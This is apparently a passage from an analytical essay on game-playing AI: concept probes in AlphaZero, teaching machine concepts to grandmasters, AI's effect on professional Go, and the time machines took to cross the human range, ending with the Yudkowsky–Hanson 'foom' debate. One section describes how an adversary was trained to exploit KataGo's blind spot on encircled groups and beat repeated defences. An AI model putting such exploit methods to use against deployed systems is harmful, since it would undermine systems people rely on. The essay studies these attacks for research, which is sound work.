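Here z is the list of activations. The fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b to bring g(z) as close as possible to the concept's value, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. The network does not change. A probe this simple can do little chess analysis of its own, so if it predicts a concept well in new positions, the network has probably already done most of that analysis. For many concepts, the same kind of probe did poorly from the raw board alone or from the activations of an untrained network.

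Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, then quickly became predictable. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report in their preprint that after 64,000 steps a probe could explain more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall evaluation.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value function from the concepts, to estimate how much each one matters to its judgement. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, was the first to become important. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about training step 32,000. By step 128,000, the relative values of the pieces were close to those that beginners are taught. Self-play had arrived at concepts that people also found useful, as it did when AlphaGo Zero rediscovered professional corner sequences.

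Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, reached a similar account by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood material, and that later versions mainly improved at judging attacks on the king. He also suspected that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term positional play, but the evidence for this is weak. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained an estimated 365 Elo points in games that began from tactical openings and 343 in games that began from positional ones.

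A successful probe shows only a correlation. The network might compute something that usually accompanies king safety, or it might compute king safety but not use it. A failed probe is also ambiguous. Later in training, Stockfish's scores for material became harder to predict from the network's last blocks. AlphaZero may have used the information in earlier blocks and then discarded it, stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or assigned the pieces different values than Stockfish does.

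Some of the probe's largest errors reflect a real disagreement with Stockfish. In 12 of the positions with these errors, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search will find it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next. The probe had apparently picked up this limited look-ahead.

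### A different route through the openings

People and AlphaZero reached similar concepts but took different routes through the openings. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy:

H = −Σₐ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of move a. The quantity 2^H is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same variety. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely. After a million steps, its entropy averaged 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven moves. Human players went the other way. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800 the entropy was only 0.33 bits, equivalent to 1.3 moves, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, or nearly four moves.

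This contrast comes partly from the way the comparison is made. A network with random parameters starts near maximum entropy, so training can hardly do anything but narrow its choices. AlphaZero's training also includes a beginner stage, whereas the human record leaves out most beginners and has only 135 games from before 1800. The figures still show that skill in chess does not require a long period devoted to one opening move.

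The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, offers a closer comparison. For many years, experts thought that the Berlin defence, in which Black brings out a second knight on the third move, was slightly worse than the usual pawn move. Kramnik made the defence popular at the top level, and many players now consider the two replies equally good. Of four AlphaZero training runs, two gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. These results support the newer human judgement over the older one, though players had corrected their mistake without the help of self-play.

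The four runs also show that self-play can largely neglect a good move. The run that most favoured the Berlin defence gave the pawn move a probability of only 2%, although the pawn move is about as good as the Berlin. A program that rarely plays a sound move gets little practice in the positions that follow.

### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people have already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that did not start from a human list. The search used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not.

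In each position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it chooses and other lines it rates as clearly worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a rejected one. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

If v represents a concept, the chosen line always contains at least as much of it as the rejected line, so the concept may be the reason for the choice. For plans meant to prevent something, the chosen line contains at most as much of the concept as the rejected line.

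This method produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Two filters removed most of them. The first kept only teachable concepts. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained this "student" to match the final version's policy on some of the examples, then tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

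The second filter was meant to ensure novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one of its later layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the raw positions varied about equally. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

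The novelty filter tests only whether an idea shows up in a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea that players already know could pass if it rarely occurs in practice or if the network represents it in an unusual way. The reactions of strong players are therefore useful additional evidence. Four grandmasters took part in the next stage, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name them in the preprint as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

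Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, without any description of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
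| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of gains and losses must have a standard error of about 0.3 or more. The improvement is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

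The study also had no control group for the human players. For the student networks, it used training on random positions as a control, which separated learning a particular concept from general improvement. Without a similar control for the grandmasters, the study can't rule out that they simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for unusual ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. The results make it plausible that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples. With four participants and about a dozen puzzles each, the study cannot show how many of the machine's concepts people can learn or whether learning them wins more games.

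In one puzzle that illustrates such a concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, which justifies a detour that seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The new part was combining the two and sacrificing the queen for only a slow advantage. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none.

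Schut and colleagues suggest that human principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, make players overlook some plans. These principles act as a prior. AlphaZero's own prior, learned through self-play, gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, but it has omissions too.

### A ring of stones

The best-known omission is in KataGo, which learned Go by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started with random parameters and played against fixed copies of KataGo, which could not adapt. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary would at first have lost every game against the full-strength KataGo, it trained against earlier, weaker versions and moved on to stronger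 ones as it improved.

Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass while it was behind on points under the computer rules it used. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack.

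The second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary steers KataGo into forming a large group in a closed ring, which KataGo then fails to save from capture. The adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search. It won 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. The extra search probably helped so little because it still relied on a value function that misjudged these positions.

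The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs can beat the adversary because it is a poor Go player. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they put every player on a single scale. Rare weaknesses also have little effect on a rating. A flaw that turns one win in 10,000 into a loss against evenly matched opponents lowers a program's rating by less than a tenth of a point, but an opponent that deliberately sets up the position that exposes the flaw can win nearly every game.

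The adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness is not limited to one KataGo network. Human experts learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several of these programs consistently.

### Why self-play missed it

In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver describes self-play as millions of small discoveries, each building on the last. A program tries something and keeps it if it works against its current opponent. It can reach new ideas this way, but it can also miss a weakness when the opponent is a copy with the same faults.

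Suppose both copies wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe. Neither attacking nor defending the ring then appears worthwhile, so their games provide few examples that would correct the value function. The noise that AlphaZero-style training adds to the search seldom exposes the error, because surrounding a large group takes many unlikely moves in a row.

Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, leaving those it rarely encounters. The adversary received a reward whenever it exploited KataGo's mistake, and it did not share KataGo's evaluation of the ring as safe. This is consistent with the theory of zero-sum games described above. A program at a Nash equilibrium would have no such weakness, but no one has shown that any Go program has reached one, and the adversary's wins prove that KataGo had not.

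Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo against the adversary did not remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three further attempts at a defence. One replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to see which of the weaknesses came from the type of network. One defended program withstood the original adversary until the researchers trained the adversary further, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. The adversary then won again with a slight variation on its old strategy.

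That result is discouraging because Go should be a favourable case. On average, the programs play far better than people, and in a zero-sum game, learning to resist attacks need not make a program worse at ordinary play. But each defence taught KataGo to handle the attacks it had met, and a slightly different attack could still beat it. A program can therefore learn to stop a particular attack without learning the general principle, which human players seem to grasp once someone has shown them the trick. These failures do not prove that a defence is impossible.

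### Positions supplied by people

Chess programs have similar weaknesses. In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose devised a position in which Black has much stronger pieces, but they are so awkwardly placed that an experienced human playing White can easily draw. Powerful chess programs judged that Black was clearly winning. Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* reports that Tom Zahavy of DeepMind and his colleagues collected 53 puzzles of this type and 15 other difficult ones. AlphaZero solved fewer than 4% of the Penrose-type puzzles and fewer than 12% of the others.

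The researchers then had AlphaZero play against itself from the puzzle positions instead of the normal starting position. After this training, it solved 96% of the Penrose puzzles and 76% of the others, so the method could find most of the solutions. AlphaZero had failed mainly because games from the normal starting position gave it almost no practice in positions like these. Because it was tested on the same positions it had practised, the results do not show that it had learned anything general about blocked positions.

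Practising known puzzles does not solve the problem of unfamiliar ones, so Zahavy's team built a group of up to ten AlphaZero players, described in *Diversifying AI* (2023). The players trained on a variety of situations and received a bonus for playing differently from one another. Another part of the system chose the player most likely to succeed in a given position. This approach helps counter the narrowing seen in the Ruy Lopez runs, where each network settled on one of two good replies and largely neglected the other.

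According to Quanta Magazine, the group beat the original AlphaZero in most matches and solved more than half of the Penrose puzzles. It also solved twice as many of the 15 other puzzles as the original, but the original had solved fewer than two, so the gain was small. The group's members had practised different things from the original, and the group had several players to choose from, so these results cannot show which change mattered more. Running many players also takes far more computation.

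The Penrose puzzles show that human knowledge can help a system without giving it human moves to imitate. People supplied positions that AlphaZero seldom reached, and it then learned to play them through self-play. A trained adversary can also reveal neglected positions, as the one trained against KataGo did without any human games, but it is trained only to beat one particular program. People can recognise that a position is a draw even when no program has yet played it correctly. A system may therefore be far stronger than any person on average and still benefit from human suggestions about which positions to practise.

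## How human players changed after the machines

Professional Go players are not allowed to use programs in official matches, so any improvement in their play there has to come from what they remember or understand. If the programs not only calculate further ahead than people but also judge positions better, professionals should be able to pick up some of that judgement. They could learn little from calculation alone, since nobody can search thousands of positions per move at the board.

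### Scoring professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo chose its own move in each position, and the researchers compared its estimates of the player's chance of winning after the two moves:

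quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. The researchers scored only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned from AI mainly in that part.

The quality of human play in Go changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The statistical model gives each player a separate baseline, so the rise does not simply reflect stronger players replacing weaker ones.

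Shin and colleagues also looked for the "novel move" in each game, the first move that produced a sequence found in no earlier game in their database. After 2016, it tended to come earlier in the game. Their regression gives the following average move quality, in percentage points relative to other moves before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
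| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap between them. But a game has only one novel move among the 60, so the extra improvement adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Nearly all of the gain came from moves that do not count as novel, although many of these followed the novel move, when the whole board position was already new. The regression therefore weakly supports the idea in the paper's title that AI improved play by increasing novelty, and Shin and colleagues leave that causal link to future research.

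### Memory or judgement

Professionals might have improved just by memorising the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement.
- They examined later moves separately. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
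- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which should end any memorised sequence. These replies improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before superhuman AI appeared, so that sequences copied from programs would no longer look new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

A competitive Go player argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go. Players learn sequences for one corner or side, and early in the game these regions barely affect one another. In one of the player's practice games, the whole-board position was new by move 7, but every move by both sides through move 36 was memorised in its local context. A player who knows ten sequences for each of the four corners can combine them in 10,000 ways,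 even before counting different orders of play. The 600,000 added moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, too few to cover all the combinations of copied patterns.

The player also points out that early positions often have more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and professionals know many of them. A move or the reply to it can therefore differ from KataGo's first choice and still come from memory. This objection weakens all four tests, but it doesn't prove that memory explains the whole gain. A better test would search the records for each local pattern and measure quality only where the pattern was new.

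The player goes further and concludes that AI has had little effect on human skill, because the measured improvement disappears after move 60, when most games are decided. The evidence for this is weaker, because real improvement late in the game could barely show up in this measure. The player explains that a one-point mistake early in an even game often lowers the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the same mistake lowers it much less once one side is far ahead.

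Improving each of a player's 30 opening moves by 0.6 percentage points adds roughly 18 percentage points to their chance of winning, which is worth about one or two points of territory. An interviewee in *go lives* says that FineArt, another superhuman program, wins about 90% of its online games against professionals even after giving them a two-stone handicap, worth 18 or 19 points of territory. Those games are casual and allow only a minute per move, which probably favours the program. Even so, professionals seem to have closed only a small part of the gap through better openings.

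### More complicated games

Professional play has also changed after the opening phase of the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studies games from 1980 to 2026 using a measure called strategic tension. It is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that one move can affect several groups of stones.

To calculate it, they treat groups of stones and contested areas as the nodes of a network. They place an extra stone on a random empty point and use KataGo to estimate how this changes who will end up owning each part of the board. After repeating this with several stones, they give the link between nodes i and j the weight

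w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) · |mean(Δᵢ · Δⱼ)| · s(i, j)

where d is the distance between the nodes, L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, Δᵢ is the change in expected ownership at node i, and s(i, j) adjusts for the size of contested areas and the number of empty points next to each group. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these weights, which rises when many strong links connect the same parts of the board. The researchers average the tension at each move across games and add up the averages for the first 200 moves.

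Professionals' tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. The increase began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, but those programs were not superhuman, and other changes in professional Go could have contributed. The analysis covers only about 150 games per four-year period, so it cannot date the changes precisely.

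General improvement is an unlikely explanation, because among amateurs tension falls as rank rises. Beginners' games have very high tension because beginners fight constantly at close quarters. Since 2016, professionals have played slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones. The tournament programs in the study spread their moves more widely and made less contact, so professionals did not simply copy where programs put their stones.

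The paper's title overstates these results. Professionals have reached more complicated positions since 2016, but that does not show they handle complexity better than their predecessors. Cerioli and colleagues counted errors only for professionals after 2016, defining an error as a move that loses more than three points by KataGo's estimate. In games that were still close, the error rate was near zero for the first 40 moves, between 5% and 10% for moves 80 to 150, and almost 15% around move 180. The same count for professionals before 2016 would show whether players had improved after the opening. Because it measures points lost rather than winning chances, it would also avoid much of the problem with the quality score.

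### Who gained, and what else changed

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined who benefited from training with AI. It analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, or 30 moves per game, where a full game usually lasts more than 200. Leela, the first superhuman program open to the public, came out in 2017. Before then, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.756 points on average, or about 30%.

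Players made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and their worst mistake in a game became smaller. They also chose the program's preferred move more often. Younger players improved more than older ones, which Choi and colleagues attribute to younger players being more open to the technology and better at using it. Players at every level improved, but the weaker ones gained most. Weaker players may have had more mistakes to correct, so their larger gain does not mean they learned more effectively.

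Comparing players with and without access to AI gives better evidence of its effect than comparing play across years. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment, also by Shin and co-authors, on Go players in the Korean army who could not use the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players who had access did. This makes it less likely that a general change in professional Go produced the whole gain. But the army players may also have had less time to study and play strong opponents, and the lack of a statistically significant improvement does not prove that they did not improve. Even a perfect comparison would show only that access helped, possibly by giving players better moves to memorise.

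AI can also change who continues to compete. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* found that the spread of AI in professional shogi narrowed differences in ability between players of the same age and probably led some to retire earlier. If the players who adapt least well leave, the average quality of play will rise even if nobody improves. Shin and colleagues avoid much of this problem in Go by using a separate baseline for each player. But these baselines can't show whether a player who improved understood the game better, memorised more openings, or studied more because AI made studying alone more productive.

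### New moves, fewer openings

Players may adopt a move for reasons other than its strength. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example from before AI. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in a popular opening. Professionals soon stopped playing it, although it had a respectable record of wins. An influential program could likewise change which moves are popular without improving anyone's understanding of the game.

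Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 games that people played against each other from 1600 to 2024. New openings spread rapidly in the early twentieth century, and many disappeared during the Cold War. Openings changed faster again with the internet and AI, but AI's effect was "modest" and "short-lived". AlphaGo's victory therefore looks like less of a break in the history of openings than many accounts suggest. However, the objection to Shin and colleagues' tests suggests that much of the copying was in how players continue in the corners, which a study of the first two moves cannot detect.

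Human players may also have begun to play more like the programs long before they could learn from them, by finding some of the same moves on their own. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of 300 years of Go games in which human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The agreement then rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available, and this later rise is hard to explain without AI.

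Opening diversity has recently declined. Beheim found that this happened as the network of professionals who play one another changed from many small groups to a few large ones. Players in separate groups can develop different habits, so closer contact could reduce diversity even without AI. *The dual edges of AI: Advancing knowledge while reducing diversity*, by Choi and the same three co-authors (PNAS Nexus, 2025), connects the loss more directly with AI. According to Cerioli and colleagues' summary, it found that play converged onto fewer patterns.

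This is compatible with the increase in novelty that Shin and colleagues measured. Novelty is how much a game differs from past games, while diversity is how much players differ from their contemporaries. If nearly everyone adopts the same new corner sequence, combining it with familiar sequences elsewhere will produce many new whole-board positions, even though players are choosing from fewer patterns. The loss of diversity could matter later if the programs share a mistake, as they did with the ring of stones, because fewer people would be playing in ways that might expose it.

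### Passing on a machine's strategy

An experiment can rule out explanations that game records leave open. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people online for a task with a strategy that people rarely find. Participants each made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed added points to their score or subtracted them. A player who avoided all losses could score at most 2,000, by following ten links worth 200 each. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and score up to 2,650.

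The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines trained by RL. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched and copied that player's solutions, then solved new networks, and the next generation could learn from their solutions. No participant saw the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

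In the 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the first people who could choose a teacher chose a machine. The strategy survived in every later generation in nine of these 15 populations and died out in the other six. Averaged over the later generations, people in populations that had begun with machines scored 309 points more than people in populations without them. The advantage fell from 405 points in the generation that learned directly from machines to 229 in the last one.

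About 30% to 50% of people in each of these generations also described the strategy in writing, though the next generation never saw the descriptions. These descriptions and people's success on new networks are good evidence that many had learned a general rule. The populations without machines served as a control group, which the grandmaster study lacked.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people:

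1. It is hard enough that people seldom find it themselves.
2. People can learn it and pass it on.
3. People can see that it works better than what they already do.

The experiment met all three conditions by design, so it shows that together they can be enough, but not that each is necessary. Pilot studies give some evidence on the separate conditions. In them, people found simple strategies without help and could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences. In a computer simulation, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners picked their teachers at random instead of by score, but the simulation depends on assumptions about how people explore and copy.

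Go meets the third condition well, because a program can show a player the estimated winning chance of every move. The second condition is harder to meet. In the experiment, people could apply one short rule, "take the early losses", to any network they saw. A Go program shows which move is better without explaining why, so a player can copy the move without learning where else the idea applies.

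## How fast machines passed through the human range

AlphaGo Zero needed only days of self-play to match and then pass what people had learned about Go over centuries. Examples like this make it attractive to claim that machines pass through the human range quickly. A few fields have records of how long machines took to do so.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology to inform forecasts about AI, has estimated when machines entered and left the human range in several tasks. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Katja Grace estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross it. She starts in 1957, when the first complete chess program apparently had a rating of around 800, similar to a human beginner's. She stops in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851.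 Kasparov had lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997, but one match is not enough to show that Deep Blue should have been rated higher. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a graph whose sources Grace could not find.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that AI took more than 30 years to cross this range. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs played better than human beginners. Grace ends the span in 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and in October DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The October version would probably have been at least Ke Jie's equal even if he could have beaten the May version in almost 89% of games.

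Image classification went much faster. ImageNet is a large collection of pictures sorted into categories, and in the usual test a program gets five guesses per picture. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), Rick Korzekwa counts three years from untrained to trained human level. Five people who tried the test without training had a median error rate of 19%. A neural network called AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. In 2015 another network reached 4.5%, below the 5.1% of the better of two people who had practised.

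| Task | Machines reached beginner or untrained level | Machines passed the best human measure | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The ImageNet figure is the least reliable. The untrained group was tiny and informal, and its best member had an error rate of only 11%, lower than AlexNet's. The trained person classified 1,500 pictures, so the 5.1% has a standard error of more than half a point, about as large as the network's lead. The human range is also narrower than in the games, because a chess champion has studied for decades, while the trained ImageNet annotator had practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody knows how well people would do if they took the task as seriously as chess.

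These spans contradict a popular argument that AI should cross the human range "in a blink". According to the argument, all human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between the least and most intelligent person must be tiny on the scale of possible minds. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes this argument and rejects it. *The range of human intelligence*, also from AI Impacts, replies that the human range is substantial compared with the range below it. Chess supports this reply, since programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before one beat Kasparov, as Grace (2015) points out in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*.

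Of the three cases, only Go had both steps, and only in the last few of its 30 years. Go programs first learned to imitate human games and then improved by self-play. The slowest and fastest cases, chess and ImageNet, did not follow this pattern. Chess programs before 2006 relied mainly on search and on rules that programmers wrote, with expert help, for judging positions. The ImageNet networks learned from pictures that people had labelled and had no second step. If they passed the human benchmark, they did so by making fewer mistakes on a task people had defined.

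### AlphaGo's late jump

A span of more than 30 years seems hard to reconcile with how sudden AlphaGo's success appeared. Scott Alexander writes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children who had a large handicap to beating everyone, but only six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating a world champion.

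The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the Future of Life Institute published Miles Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which examined how much of the jump came from hardware. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind reported used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor. It was only slightly stronger than the existing programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than Zen's newest version. The largest used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Extra hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. Under the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99%.

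The size of the jump in Go depended partly on when a well-funded team decided to try. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, more hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman level in one step. Ten or twenty years earlier, the algorithms would probably not have reached superhuman level. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, far more than earlier Go programs had.

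Other programs had been improving too. Facebook's darkfmcts3, which also combined neural networks with tree search, had gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan on the amateur scale. An experimental version of Zen briefly ranked at 7 dan in January 2016. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was about a year too early. But Brundage notes that progress then slowed for a while, so the same calculation a few years later would probably have given a later date. The accuracy of Yamashita's prediction is therefore only weak evidence that AlphaGo was on trend.

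Progress through the top Go ranks may also look faster because of how the ranks are spaced. Grace notes that the top ranks seem closer together than the lower ones, so a program improving at a steady rate would pass through them quickly.

The jump of 2015 and 2016 combined a sudden increase in computing power with new algorithms. The later gains came mostly from better algorithms. AlphaGo Master was far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, yet it ran on a fraction of the chips.

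### Slowing at the frontier or passing through

The two-step story leads to two opposite predictions about what happens when a system reaches the level of the best people. One is that progress, which was fast while there was human data to learn from, slows because the examples run out and each further advance has to come from trial and error. The other is that the system passes human level without slowing, as in Go, because human ability is just one point on a longer scale.

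Brundage took the second view, saying that "human-level" is not a magical stopping point. His other example was Atari video games, where AI systems were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015. Soon afterwards, their average score across the games was about six times the human level.

Chess ratings allow a comparison over a longer period. The best program's rating rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. Grace gives the best rating in July 2020 as 3558, so programs gained about 47 points a year after passing the best human. The comparison is rough because the early rating is unreliable and modern programs earn their ratings largely against one another, but chess programs do not appear to have slowed at the human level. Progress on ImageNet did slow after 2015, but an error rate of 4.5% leaves little room for improvement, so the slowdown is weak evidence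 about the effect of reaching human level.

A system's improvement should slow if it depends on human examples and nothing replaces them when they run out. Chess programs improved because computers got faster and programmers found better methods, neither of which required stronger human players to learn from. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself. Progress in language models is more likely to slow, because most of their early progress came from human text. For them, which prediction is right depends on whether RL and other new sources of training data can replace that text.

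### What AlphaGo Zero did and did not settle

In October 2017, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about what it implied for the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Hanson is an economist. They had debated for years whether a single AI project could "foom", meaning improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought this was unlikely because he expected broad ability to require a lot of knowledge and many specialised parts that no single project could build quickly.

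Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the new program counted against Hanson's position in three ways:

- Centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be dispensable. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better than its predecessors.
- The program was simple, and one laboratory had built it without buying specialised parts from a wider industry.
- Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond all of them in two years. This happened without any AI improving its own design, which had been Yudkowsky's main reason to expect sudden progress.

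He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system with known rules, and answered that people still took centuries to learn to play it well. He argued that anyone who relies on the objection must also assume that the real world contains vital facts that are hard for even a very fast thinker to learn, and that AI systems cannot quickly absorb these facts from people. He wanted this assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

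Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting a straight line to data. None of them had brought human-level general AI close, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most software solves problems by combining simple tools in very complicated ways, so he expected broad ability to need this kind of complexity too. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. He considered the complexity of the broadest existing systems the best evidence about broad systems, and thought one capable but narrow program provided little.

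Yudkowsky's two-year figure depends on where he starts counting. Grace starts at beginner level and gets more than 30 years for Go, and Brundage shows that programs were already strong amateurs before AlphaGo. But Yudkowsky was right that the last stage was fast, and that stage matters most if the concern is how much warning people will get. His claim about human knowledge is weaker than it looks, because part of the improvement came from a better network.

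Language models later provided the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for, since they are far broader than any game program. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay years afterwards, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard network with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without further training for each task. This supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity. It also undermines part of the assumption he wanted written down, because these models absorbed a great deal of human knowledge quickly. But they depended on an enormous body of human writing to do so, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters.

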